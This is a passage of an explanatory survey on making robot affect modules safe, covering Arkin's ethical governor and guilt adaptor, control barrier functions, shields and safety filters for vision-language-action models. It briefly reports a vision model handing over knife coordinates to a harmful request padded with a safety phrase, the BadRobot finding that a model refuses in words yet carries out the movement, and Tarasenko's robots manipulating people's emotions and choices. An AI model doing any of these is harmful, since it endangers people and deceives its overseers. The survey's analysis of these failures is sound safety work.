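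Even with perfect perception, the rules cover only the situations their designers anticipated. The rule that saved the mourners protects only landmarks, so it would not have applied if they had gathered in an open field.

The governor can also fall back on not firing, which never injures a bystander, but a home robot has no such safe fallback when a falling person needs its support.

### The ethical adaptor and its guilt value

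The ethical adaptor responds when the governor has underestimated civilian damage. After each attack, the robot assesses the actual damage using its own sensors, reports from troops on the ground and other intelligence. Guilt increases if the actual damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin. It can also increase when operators or friendly troops criticise the robot. Arkin and colleagues stress that "guilt" is only the name of a variable and does not imply that the robot feels anything.

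They adapted the calculation from a model by the psychologists Smits and De Boeck, which gives the probability P that a person will feel guilty in a particular situation:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(β − θ)

Here β is the power of the situation to induce guilt, θ is the person's guilt threshold and a is a weight for the situation. When β equals θ, the probability is one half. The value of β is a weighted sum of the situation's components βₖ, plus an adjustment τ:

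β = Σ σₖβₖ + τ

The adaptor uses the right-hand side of the first equation as an amount instead of a probability, so each incident adds a(β − θ) to the robot's guilt. The commander's side supplies several of the settings: θ is fixed at the start of the mission, τ comes from operator input, and a depends on how important the mission is. In the demonstration, a is 1 for a mission of low military necessity, 0.75 for a medium one and 0.5 for a high one. The components have these weights:

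| Damage found after an attack | Weight σ |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 |

Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive class has the lowest. When guilt passes a class's threshold, the robot cannot use that class for the rest of the mission. When guilt reaches the overall maximum, set at 100 in the demonstration, the robot cannot use any of its weapons but can still do reconnaissance.

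### Guilt in a simulated mission

Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the adaptor on a simulated unmanned helicopter with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The mission was of medium necessity. The helicopter bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then found that two noncombatants had died, and the robot itself detected a badly damaged civilian building. Both misjudgements counted as one unit, which gave

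0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The guilt value exceeded the threshold for bombs, so the robot could no longer use them and attacked its next target with a missile. The robot again underestimated the civilian casualties. The guilt value reached 100, and the adaptor disabled every weapon.

The sum omits θ and τ, so both were presumably zero. It also multiplies zero by infinity, which gives "not a number" in standard computer arithmetic, and a test of whether that result exceeds a threshold is always false. A program that evaluated the formula literally would therefore never withdraw a weapon. The demonstration evidently treated the product as zero.

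With these weights, guilt mostly measures how far the damage exceeds what the robot predicted or the mission allows, not the number of people killed. If the robot predicts civilian deaths correctly and the mission allows them, the comparison of estimated and actual damage triggers no guilt. The table of weights suggests that every noncombatant death should add a little, but even then each allowed death would add only 0.75 points in this mission, and it would take 134 to reach the maximum. Guilt also builds up more slowly in more important missions. The same bombing would have added 77 points in a low-necessity mission and 38.5 in a high-necessity one.

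The adaptor's main limitation is that it acts only after harm has occurred. Two civilians had died before the robot lost the use of its bombs, and more died before it lost the use of its missiles. The adaptor also depends on somebody discovering the harm, as the ground forces did in the simulation. Arkin and colleagues chose all the numbers arbitrarily and call the system a proof of concept, so the simulation shows that the mechanism runs as designed but can't be used to estimate how many lives it would save.

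### One-way coupling

Guilt in this architecture is an example of one-way coupling, in which an affective state can add restrictions to a robot's behaviour but never remove them. Let A be the set of actions that the explicit rules allow, and A(e) the set that remains when the affective state has the value e. The coupling is one-way if A(e) is a subset of A for every e.

Applied without limits, the formula could lower the robot's guilt and relax a restriction. For example, if an incident has a β of 20 and the robot's θ is 30, the formula gives −7.5 in a medium-necessity mission. Arkin and colleagues prevent this by specifying that guilt can only increase during a mission. They also specify that only an operator's override or a review after the mission can lift a complete ban on weapons, whatever happens to the guilt value. The lower value of a in an important mission makes new restrictions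 less likely, but it does not cancel existing ones.

A low-battery state in the home robot could follow the same principle. It might stop the robot from starting new errands, and fear might make the robot keep a full metre away from people, but neither could reduce the half-metre minimum distance. Engineers could test this without injury data by setting the affective state to each possible value in many situations and checking that the list of allowed actions never grows. The test would not detect whether the module distorts the robot's perception, so the rules would also need sensor data that the module cannot influence.

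One-way coupling doesn't guarantee safety, because some restrictions are dangerous. For example, if fear removed "move closer" from the options of a robot beside a falling person, the robot couldn't move in to help, even though the coupling was one-way. Affect therefore must not be able to remove actions the robot may need to protect somebody.

Restrictions that only grow can also make a robot useless. Soldiers can send the helicopter home for a review, but a care robot that accumulated guilt from complaints might refuse most tasks after a bad week. A resident who disliked the robot could disable it by criticising it often enough. Designers could let the added restrictions fade over time, and the coupling would still be one-way as long as the original rules remained.

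Guilt suits this arrangement because it responds to harm to others, whereas fear responds to threats to the robot. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue that a robot does not need to plead self-defence and should value civilian lives above its own existence. Their architecture avoids the conflict in the hallway because it gives the robot no drive to preserve itself.

### Who may lift a restriction

Human overrides are similarly asymmetric. A single operator can stop an attack immediately, but Arkin and colleagues want authorisation from two people before the robot may fire against the governor's decision. The operator must first read and acknowledge each rule the attack would break, and the system then reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to omit the option to override a decision not to fire, so that the robot can err only by not firing.

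The design combines the governor's decision with the operator's override using an exclusive-or, so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose an operator sees a child near the target and overrides the governor's permission to fire. If the governor withdraws its permission at the same moment, the override turns that refusal back into permission. The two-person rule prevents this only if the software checks at that instant which way the decision is changing. Designers could avoid the problem with a separate stop signal that can only withhold permission, and a stop button on a home robot should work the same way.

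### Objections to the military use

Critics mostly ask who would be responsible if such a robot committed a war crime. According to Arkin and colleagues, the philosopher Robert Sparrow considers fully autonomous weapons unethical because the laws of war require someone to be responsible, and it would be unjust to blame a commander for what the robot did. Peter Asaro raises a similar concern about the loss of responsibility. Andreas Matthias argues that the operator of a machine that learns can no longer predict its behaviour. The social scientist Perri 6 describes how hard it is to divide blame among programmers, designers, soldiers, commanders and politicians, and assumes that robots would set aside their rules of engagement in certain emergencies.

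Arkin and colleagues respond with a "responsibility advisor", a program that makes the operator accept responsibility before the mission. The operator must read and accept every obligation to use force and any prohibition that has changed since training, then type their name. In reply to Matthias, they keep the rules in a form people can inspect and allow no learned changes during a mission. They also reject the idea that a robot might set aside its own rules, and leave that decision to people. They point out that cruise missiles and some other existing weapons already use force with some autonomy, and that people do not generally consider these weapons unethical.

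A signature establishes who is answerable, but blaming that person is still unfair because signing gives them no more control over the robot. There is also little evidence for the advisor. In the feasibility test, an experimenter played an untrained user in two scenarios, and the program displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions. The test did not examine whether operators who see these screens make better decisions or just click through them.

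Arkin argues more broadly that autonomous weapons could save civilians because they may eventually behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers do. A robot that does not fear for its life can wait for better information before it fires, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. This argument depends on the robot being able to tell civilians from combatants, an ability the architecture assumes but does not provide. None of the simulations compared the robot with soldiers. In the original report, quoted by Schneier (2008) in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin calls the work "very preliminary". Arkin later told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers on such projects get little or no feedback from the US Department of Defense, so it was unclear whether the military would ever use the architecture.

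### Choosing only from approved actions

Tarasenko (2010), in *The Inverse Task of the Reflexive Game Theory*, has the robot work out in advance which actions are acceptable, whereas the governor checks each action after it is proposed. One module uses a mathematical theory of how group members influence each other to calculate D, the set of actions the robot would choose. Another module applies Asimov's laws to all the available actions and keeps an approved set, U. The robot chooses an action that belongs to both sets. If there is none, it ignores its preferences and chooses from U.

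Tarasenko's robot has no affect module, but fear could easily be part of the process that produces D. In the hallway, the rules would approve only "stop", so the filter would have the same effect as the hard limit on risk.

In Tarasenko's main example, a climber has fallen into a crevasse and a second climber wants to attempt a risky rescue. Inaction would break the First Law, so the only approved action is for the robot to carry out the rescue itself. Tarasenko calculates the robot's preferences for all 16 combinations of influence from the two climbers. In 12 of them, D contains no approved action and the fallback applies. The robot attempts the rescue in all 16 cases because U contains only that action. The example confirms that the robot's preferences can't override the filter, but it doesn't test the hard part, deciding what belongs in U, which Tarasenko does by hand.

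The scheme also doesn't specify what the robot should do when U is empty, which can happen because the First Law forbids both causing harm and allowing it. The robot would then need something like a priority rule.

More disturbingly, the robot also applies the filter to people, trying to influence them to choose approved actions. In another of Tarasenko's examples, two robot babysitters influence children to play with a ball instead of climbing a tree. In the mountain example, no influence can make the second climber choose only the approved action. The robot therefore puts him into "frustration", Tarasenko's term for a state in which a person cannot decide. It does this by turning its alliance with the trapped climber into a conflict, for example by ignoring that climber's orders.

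*Emotionally Colorful Reflexive Games* (Tarasenko, 2011) extends the method to emotions. It represents each of eight emotional states as a combination of high or low pleasure, arousal and dominance. In a worked example, a director can completely determine the emotional state of two of three advisers. Tarasenko asserts that the technique has no serious negative effect on people and recommends it for robots, but reports no test with people. A filter that checks only for physical danger would allow such manipulation. Designers who want to prevent it must also prohibit deception and emotional pressure.

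### A home robot that considers the user's mood

Tuttösí, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Good Things Come in Trees*, designed rules for a home robot that fetches objects. They arranged the rules in a behaviour tree, a control structure that runs checks and actions in a set order. The robot hands over an object only if the request passes every check, including those on the user's age, the context and the privacy settings.

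Some objects are tagged as "dangerous", such as knives, or "mind-altering", such as medicines with a risk of overdose. Tuttösí and colleagues compare these tags to people's quick negative reactions to certain objects. When somebody requests a dangerous object, the robot starts a 30-minute cool-down period during which it is more cautious about further requests. For a mind-altering object, the period is four hours, and the robot won't hand over anything in the vehicle category during that time.

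The robot also estimates how positive or negative the user's emotion is and how intense. Extreme anger puts the user in a red zone, where the robot refuses most requests for tagged objects. If the user is extremely sad, the robot asks more questions and sets more limits, partly to reduce the risk of suicide. A request must pass every check, so a four-year-old can't get a knife even when calm. But if the robot mistakes an angry adult for a calm one, the mood check offers no protection.

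The cool-down period is closer to an affective state, since the robot stores it and becomes more cautious while it lasts. One of its rules may accidentally break one-way coupling. When the robot refuses a request for a tagged object, it resets the current cool-down to that object's period. Suppose a user takes a sleeping pill at 10 p.m., which blocks the car keys until 2 a.m. At 10:30 p.m. the user asks for a knife and the robot refuses. Read literally, the rule replaces the remaining three and a half hours with the knife's 30 minutes, so the keys become available at 11 p.m. Designers could prevent this by having the robot keep the later of the two end times.

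Tuttösí and colleagues prefer the robot to err on the side of refusal, because the average user can get the object without help. People with limited mobility, who are among the users such robots are meant to assist, are the least able to do so. A refusal might harm someone in severe distress who can't reach their medicine. The design is still a proposal, which its developers say others could test in simulation or on a real robot, so nobody yet knows how often it would refuse a reasonable request or grant a dangerous one.

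### Affect that only informs people

Another way to protect action selection from affect is to disconnect the two. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, calculate an emotion-like signal solely to show a human teacher how a robot's learning is going. Teachers often assume that a robot that keeps failing isn't learning, even when its internal estimates are improving. The signal, called Insight, is meant to resemble a person's "Aha!" moment. It averages the size of the most recent learning errors:

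Insight(t) = (1/N) Σ |δ(t−i)|, for i = 1 to N

The error δ is the difference between the value the learner expected and the sum of the reward it received and its updated estimate of future reward. Hilpert and colleagues tested the signal with a simulated cleaning robot on an 8 × 8 grid, computing it from the last five errors. The robot gained 0.5 points for removing dirt and 1 point for reaching the exit, and lost 1 point for breaking a vase. Insight rose sharply early in training, before the robot's performance visibly improved, and mostly faded as the robot mastered the task.

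The robot learns by a standard method, and the Insight signal does not directly affect its actions. However, a teacher who sees the signal may give different instructions, which could change what the robot learns. Hilpert and colleagues have not yet tested how teachers respond, and they warn that people may trust the robot too much or be manipulated through such signals.

The formula also ignores whether a surprise is good or bad. At the start of training, when all the estimates are zero, breaking a vase and reaching the exit each raise Insight by 0.2. Over the whole simulation, the vases produced by far the highest average Insight. A teacher who took the signal to mean "the robot has understood something" might be encouraged just after the robot had hit a person. A separate warning for harmful events would avoid this confusion without giving the signal any influence over the motors.

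### Emotions that choose between ethical theories

Arkin's later work gives emotion more power. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to extend the guilt research to compassion, empathy and remorse in robots that care for children or older people. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) set out a plan for a robot that consults several ethical theories. Utilitarianism recommends the action with the best overall consequences, Kant's theory requires the robot to follow absolute duties such as not lying, and W. D. Ross's theory allows a more important duty to override a lesser one. *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next* (2019), an extended abstract from the same project, explains that emotions would settle disagreements between the theories.

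The researchers planned to present 100 to 200 members of the public with difficult situations and ask ethics experts what each theory would recommend. The robot would search these stored cases for one similar to its current situation, and the emotional state of the people involved, or a simulated state of its own, would influence which recommendation it followed. Empathy and guilt use the same formula, a(β − θ). The planned tests included a robot that loses a game to a child on purpose and one that helps an older person sort pills.

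Guilt could only take weapons away, but here a change in emotion can also permit something that another theory forbids. Suppose a resident puts a pill in the wrong compartment and is close to tears. If rising empathy shifts the robot from Kant's theory to a utilitarian one, it might say that everything is fine to spare the resident's feelings. Arkin and colleagues recognise that deception in this task involves a trade-off with safety, but the 2019 paper reports no results, so it can't show how the robot would handle it. Designers could add a rule outside the emotional arbitration that the robot must always get a misplaced pill corrected, and let empathy influence only how it tells the resident.

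## Mathematical guarantees for motion near people

A mathematical proof, unlike the demonstrations of the ethical governor, can cover every command that an affect module could send. Engineers usually put a safety filter between the module and the motors, and prove that under stated assumptions the filter's output never causes one specified hazard, such as the robot coming within half a metre of a person. They can rely on the proof without understanding the module, but they have to check the proof's assumptions, several of which an affect module can undermine.

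### The control barrier function

Many of these filters use a control barrier function, a formula h that is zero or positive when the robot is in a safe state and negative when it is not. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the method with cars in mind. For a home robot, h can be the distance d to the nearest person minus a safety margin m:

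h = d − m

At every control step, the filter picks the motion closest to the requested one that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may use up the remaining distance. The robot may approach quickly while h is large, but must slow down as h shrinks.

Suppose the margin is 0.5 metres and α is 1 per second. The robot is 1.5 metres from a person who is sitting still, and an "excited" affect module requests 1.4 metres per second straight towards them. Since h is 1.0, the filter cuts the speed to 1.0 metres per second. At 0.8 metres, h is 0.3, so the filter allows only 0.3 metres per second. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, their speed counts against the allowance, so at 1.5 metres the robot has to stop, and at 0.8 metres it has to back away at 0.7 metres per second.

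| Distance (m) | h (m) | Speed towards a still person (m/s) | Speed towards a person approaching at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.4, as requested | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |

If h shrinks as fast as the rule allows, it follows the curve h(0)e^(−αt), and otherwise it stays above that curve. The curve never reaches zero, so a robot that starts outside the margin never enters it. Starting 1.5 metres away, the excited robot would be 87 centimetres from the seated person after one second, 64 after two and 55 after three.

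In the general form given in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), any controller can supply the requested motion. Excitement, fear or a low battery can therefore change the requested motion but not the limit on the robot's approach. With this filter, no fear gain could have made the robot in the hallway retreat towards the person behind it.

The filter limits only the robot's speed towards the person. If the robot requests 1.4 metres per second at 45 degrees to the line between them, the requested velocity has components of about 1.0 metre per second towards the person and 1.0 sideways. At a distance of 0.8 metres, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.3 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. An excited robot could therefore pass somebody at full speed, just over half a metre away, unless its designers added a separate speed limit.

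The filter also doesn't plan, so another component has to propose detours. If a robot with a nearly empty battery keeps requesting the direct route to a charger behind a seated person, the filter slows the robot almost to a standstill in front of the person.

### When affect changes the filter's settings

If an affect module can change the margin, the proof may hold for a distance that nobody would consider safe. Suppose fear lowers m from 0.5 to 0.2 metres. A robot 0.5 metres from a person may then approach at 0.3 metres per second, and the filter guarantees only that it stays at least 0.2 metres away. Raising the margin is consistent with one-way coupling, but a sudden increase can also be unsafe. If fear raises m to 1 metre while the robot is 0.8 metres from a person, h drops to −0.2 and the robot has to back away immediately, perhaps into someone else.

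The effect of α is less obvious. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) uses a single parameter to set how aggressively the filter intervenes. This helps engineers tune a filter, but they may also be tempted to connect the parameter to the robot's emotional state. In theory, any positive α protects the margin, even if it varies with the robot's mood, because h can still only decay towards zero.

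Real robots need time to brake, however. A robot that follows the limit at speed v has to decelerate at a rate of αv. Suppose its top speed is 1.4 metres per second and it can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared. With α = 1, it needs to brake at no more than 1.4 metres per second squared, which it can do. With α = 10, the filter lets it drive at full speed until h is only 0.14 metres. Stopping from that speed takes 0.49 metres, so the robot comes to rest 15 centimetres from the person. With these brakes, α can be at most about 1.4, and an affect module that raised it further would break the guarantee even if it left the margin unchanged.

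Designers can include braking in the barrier function, for example by subtracting the stopping distance from h. They may have to do so anyway, because the basic method works only if the control input affects dh/dt directly, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). Speed commands do, but a motor command that sets acceleration changes the speed only a moment later. Engineers use higher-order barrier functions for robots controlled by acceleration.

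### When no safe motion exists

The proof also assumes that the robot can always carry out some motion that satisfies the inequality. If the home robot can reverse at only 0.5 metres per second and a person walks towards it at 1 metre per second, no such motion exists once they are less than a metre apart. A wall behind the robot causes the same problem sooner. For robots with linear equations of motion, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate in advance where a filter has a solution, and identifies conflicts that no choice of gain can resolve.

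As with any hard constraint, much depends on what the software does when it finds no solution. The robot-arm filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) executes the original command. With an affect module upstream, this default would send commands influenced by fear or excitement to the motors unfiltered, just when the filter could find no safe command. For the home robot, a better default would be to reverse as fast as possible when the way is clear and stop otherwise.

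Small errors weaken the guarantee more gradually. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that a robot subject to disturbances stays within an enlarged version of the safe set. In the distance example, if h can fall up to δ metres per second faster than the filter calculates, the guaranteed distance shrinks by δ/α. When α is 1, wheel slip of 0.1 metres per second reduces the distance by 10 centimetres. If the filter ignores the speed of a person walking at 1 metre per second, the reduction is 1 metre, twice the margin. A larger α makes the reduction smaller but requires harder braking.

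### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture lets a complex controller run the robot as long as a simpler one could still take over safely. The complex controller may contain an affect module and neural networks that nobody can verify. Engineers verify the simple controller and the switch that transfers control to it while a safe takeover is still possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* introduces the wider family of methods that includes Simplex.

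The home robot's simple controller could just brake. Suppose the switch checks the distance every 0.1 seconds. At 1.4 metres per second, the robot covers 0.14 metres before the next check and another 0.49 while braking. The switch therefore has to act at 1.13 metres to keep the robot half a metre from a seated person. Until then, the switch does not limit the excited robot's speed, whereas the barrier filter with α = 1 would start to slow it at 1.9 metres.

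A controller that only brakes can't keep the robot at a distance from somebody who keeps walking towards it, but it can guarantee that the robot has stopped before they touch. A person walking at 1 metre per second covers 0.8 metres during the last interval between checks and the braking that follows, so the switch would have to act at 1.43 metres. Even this weaker guarantee is difficult for a two-legged robot, because the robot must keep its balance after it stops and the reserve controller can't be very simple.

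### Shields for rules about sequences

Some safety rules concern the order of events. Suppose a kitchen robot must never hold a knife while a person is in the kitchen. The robot needs one time step to pick up the knife and two to put it back in the drawer, and a person can come at most one step closer during each time step. If the robot checked only whether the rule was currently satisfied, it could pick up the knife while somebody was standing just outside the door, and that person could enter before the robot put it away.

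A shield prevents this by blocking any action that would take the robot out of the situations in which it can obey the rule indefinitely, however strongly its affective state favours that action. Engineers calculate these situations in advance. Holding the knife is safe only while everyone is at least two steps from the kitchen, which gives the robot time to return it. Picking it up is safe only if everyone is at least three steps away. The guarantee depends on the model of what people can do, so a child who runs two steps at a time could still reach the robot while it is holding the knife.

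Engineers normally write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms for "always" and "eventually". RoboGuard, a system covered in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to translate ordinary sentences into this form. For example, "Stay away from the laptop" becomes a formula requiring the distance between the arm and the laptop to always exceed a set value. A shield can enforce the formula perfectly and still be unsafe if the translation is wrong.

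The translation is also slow. Li and colleagues describe an architecture in which components that reason about language run about once per second and geometric filters run about a hundred times per second. The home robot can travel 1.4 metres in a second, so the slow component should set the limits and the fast one should enforce them.

### Emotional movement that leaves the task undisturbed

An affect module used only for expression can disturb a robot's work, for example if an excited gesture jerks a cup of hot tea. *Exploiting the Robot Kinematic Redundancy for Emotion Conveyance to Humans* (Claret, Venture and Basañez, 2017) limits emotional expression to joint motions that leave the robot's main task undisturbed. This works when the robot has more joints than the task needs, just as a person can move an elbow while holding a cup still.

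Let q̇ be the speeds of the joints and ẋ the velocity of the hand. The two are related by ẋ = Jq̇, where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that depends on the arm's current posture. In its simplest form, the method sets the joint speeds to

q̇ = J⁺ẋ(task) + (I − J⁺J) q̇(emotion)

J⁺, the pseudoinverse of J, converts the desired hand movement into joint speeds, and I is the identity matrix. The term in brackets projects the emotional movement onto the null space, the set of joint motions that don't move the hand. Multiplying the bracketed term by J gives J − JJ⁺J, which is zero because JJ⁺J = J for every pseudoinverse. Emotional movement of any strength therefore adds nothing to the hand's movement.

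In a minimal example, one carriage moves along a rail and carries a second carriage, which holds the hand. The hand's position is the sum of the two joint positions, so J = [1 1]. If the velocity command from excitement is 0.4 metres per second for the first joint and zero for the second, the projection changes these values to 0.2 and −0.2, so the lower carriage moves while the hand stays still.

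This proof covers the task but not the safety of a person who might be standing next to the lower carriage or the elbow. A barrier filter can protect that person if it covers the whole arm and acts after the robot has combined the task with the emotional movement. If designers add emotional gestures after the filter, its guarantee no longer applies to what the motors do.

Hagane and Venture (2022), in *Robotic Manipulator's Expressive Movements Control Using Kinematic Redundancy*, applied the method to a seven-joint arm built for productive work. Moving a ball along a path uses three of the arm's seven degrees of freedom if the ball's orientation doesn't matter, which leaves four for expression. They replace J⁺ with Jᵀ(JJᵀ + kI)⁻¹, where k is a small positive number. This avoids erratic speeds near postures in which the arm can't move its hand in some direction, but the two terms no longer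 cancel exactly. In the carriage example with k = 0.01, the hand drifts at 2 millimetres per second. Near such a posture, JJᵀ can be as small as k in one direction, and then half of the disturbance in that direction reaches the hand.

People also have to recognise the emotion. Claret and colleagues showed 30 participants the movements of a humanoid Pepper robot, and the participants recognised happiness and sadness very well, calm moderately well and fear poorly. Hagane and Venture kept their robot arm within the speed limits of ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people, and people who watched videos of it had trouble telling its emotions apart. Jerky, fast and sweeping movements express emotion well, but safety limits restrict them most.

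### Safety layers for vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model may have no separate affect module for engineers to cap, so it is useful to put a filter at the model's output, where it acts on the requested movement whatever produced it. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a filter, called AEGIS, to an existing model without retraining it. A vision-language model uses the instruction and a view of the scene to select one obstacle as the most critical, and a detector and depth cameras locate it. AEGIS then encloses the obstacle and the robot's hand in ellipsoids, uses the gap between the ellipsoids as h, and corrects the requested movement with α = 10.

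Hu and colleagues prove that the hand can't collide with the obstacle if the system has identified and measured the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the hand and the obstacle. They ran 1,600 simulated episodes in which a robot arm handled objects near obstacles. With the filter, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent, and task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent.

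Although the theorem is correct, nearly a third of the episodes still included a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions mainly to perception errors, in which the system picked the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. Before fitting the ellipsoid, the system discards the 20 per cent of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre. This removes stray readings, but with a person it could also remove an outstretched arm. Some collisions involved parts of the robot's arm that the safety filter does not guard.

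The filter can also move the robot into positions that were rare in the model's training data, where it may behave erratically. In the longest tasks, the success rate fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent.

Agarwal and Raghunathan's safety filter covers the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper, and tracks an obstacle as it moves. Across six simulated conditions, the filter reduced the share of episodes in which the arm knocked or pushed the obstacle from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent, compared with 35.7 per cent for AEGIS. In physical trials, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed its task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without.

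Better cameras would not remove all the remaining collisions. In one simulated condition, the collision rate was 46.0 per cent without a filter and 18.4 per cent with a filter given the obstacle's exact shape and motion. The filter only approximates how the forearm moves, applies its corrections in discrete steps and doesn't include the obstacle's velocity in its inequality. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result and do not claim a guarantee for the working system.

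In the same condition, late sensing led to more collisions. The arm collided in 23 to 25 per cent of episodes when the filter updated the obstacle's position at least once per second, in 28 per cent when it did so every two seconds, and in 30 per cent when it never did. The obstacle moved at only 5 centimetres per second. A person walking at 1 metre per second moves twenty times as fast, so the equivalent of a one-second update would be one every 0.05 seconds.

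A filter can also protect the wrong object. This happened in 6 of 624 episodes, when the vision-language model gave the obstacle a plausible but incorrect name. An affect module that redirected the robot's attention could make this kind of error systematic. The risk is greatest when the filter and the robot's policy share their perception. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the vision-language-action model's attention to guide its filter. If fear drew that attention to a barking dog, both the policy and the filter might lose track of the person.

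None of these tests used people as obstacles. They show that a filter can greatly reduce collisions with bottles and boxes, which mostly stand still or move slowly. But people are harder to enclose in an ellipsoid and can change direction at any moment.

### Safety through training

Developers can also train the model itself to avoid unsafe actions. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to maximise task reward while keeping the expected number of safety violations below a limit. Their simulated robot had to find and fetch objects in homes with fragile items, narrow corners and dangerous equipment. Compared with the best earlier method, violations fell by 83.58 per cent and task success rose slightly. In the hardest task, which combined finding an object with picking it up, the violation count fell from 43.4 to 8.1, so the trained robot was still far from free of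 violations.

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over many runs. If the limit is 0.1 violations per run, a robot that commits ten violations in one run out of a hundred and none in the other 99 meets it. If the robot's fear signal was strong only in that one run, the robot could meet the limit and still be dangerous whenever its fear signal was strong.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, criticise this kind of training for enforcing safety only softly. They add a safety critic, a neural network that estimates

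V(s) = max min γᵗℓ(sₜ)

Here ℓ is a safety margin that is negative during a violation, and γ is a discount factor. The minimum is over all future moments, and the maximum is over all the ways the robot could act. A negative V means the robot will eventually violate the constraint whatever it does. During training, when the critic rates the model's action as safe, the model learns only from the task reward. Otherwise it learns only from the safety estimate.

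This separation would also help with an affect module that changes the reward. Doubling the value of charging would have no direct effect on what the robot learns in a situation the critic has flagged, because the reward isn't used there. With a soft penalty, the doubled value could outweigh the penalty.

Across five test environments, ShieldVLA's violation costs were on average 57 per cent lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 0.13 higher. The trained robot runs without a shield, despite the method's name. The critic learns from safety scores that a vision-language model assigns to camera images. These scores contain errors, so Tayal and Nambi report safety as a measured result. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead uses a video model to predict the safety costs of an action before the robot takes it, so some of the trial and error happens in predicted scenes.

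Training and filtering complement each other. A trained model can avoid knocking a glass off a crowded table without anyone writing a formula for it, and a filter still restricts the motion if an emotional state leads the model to output a command it rarely produced in training.

### Safety rules written only into a prompt

Some robots have neither a filter nor safety training, and rely on a sentence in the instructions to a language model. In *Trinity*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a humanoid robot that uses a vision-language model to locate objects and a language model to plan actions. They asked the vision model to locate a knife handle, in a request that included both the phrase "without harming humans" and a stated purpose of hurting someone, and it returned the coordinates. The planner, whose prompt contained a rule against handling dangerous objects or harming people,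 refused.

Sun and colleagues conclude that their modular design ensures the safety of the whole system, but they report only this one refusal. The rule is only an input to the planner, so nothing outside the planner would stop the arm if the planner failed to apply it. A barrier filter, by contrast, limits the arm's approach even when the planner fails. The rule is also too broad if read literally, because it would prevent the robot from picking up a knife that a toddler was about to reach.

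Vision-language-action models in particular respond unpredictably to wording. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, observe that instructions with similar meanings can produce drastically different behaviour, and that a model may ignore its instructions altogether. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes another problem, which the developers of the BadRobot attack identified. A model that produces both words and movements can refuse a harmful request in words while still assigning enough probability to the harmful movement to carry it out.

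Jeong and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee about how prompts affect a robot's performance. Their system rewrites the robot's instructions only when a score predicts an improvement. They set the score's threshold using test cases in which rewriting made the robot less successful, so that at most a chosen fraction of such cases would pass. The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the test cases. "Harm" here means a lower success rate, so the method could improve a robot's success at a dangerous task without violating the guarantee.

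Prompts remain attractive because they can express rules that a minimum distance can't. A robot has to come closer than half a metre to hand over any object, so designers must relax the margin for handovers. The barrier filter can then slow the movement, but it doesn't distinguish a knife from a spoon or a distressed person from a cook. A language model may recognise these differences. To avoid relying on the prompt alone, designers could have the model label the object and the situation, and have a separate program keep the gripper closed whenever the label is "knife" and no authorised adult has confirmed the handover. The affect module could not then override the rule by making the handover seem more valuable, though it could still cause harm if it influenced the label.

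## Emotion representations in language models that control robots

If a language model plans a robot's actions, the robot may have emotion-like states even though nobody built an affect module. In many recent robots, a language model plans the steps and interacts with people, and a vision-language-action model turns each step into movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson et al., 2025) gives Figure and Google DeepMind as examples of companies that use this arrangement.

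Language models learn to predict text, most of it written by people. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one, so a model predicts better if it represents emotions. Developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant, but they can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) suggests that the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people, including how emotions affect their behavior.

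In the hallway example, fear was a gain in a formula, so a designer could cap it. In a language model, researchers first have to find the corresponding state in the model's internal activity, then show that it influences the model's choices rather than merely accompanying them.

### How researchers find an emotion vector

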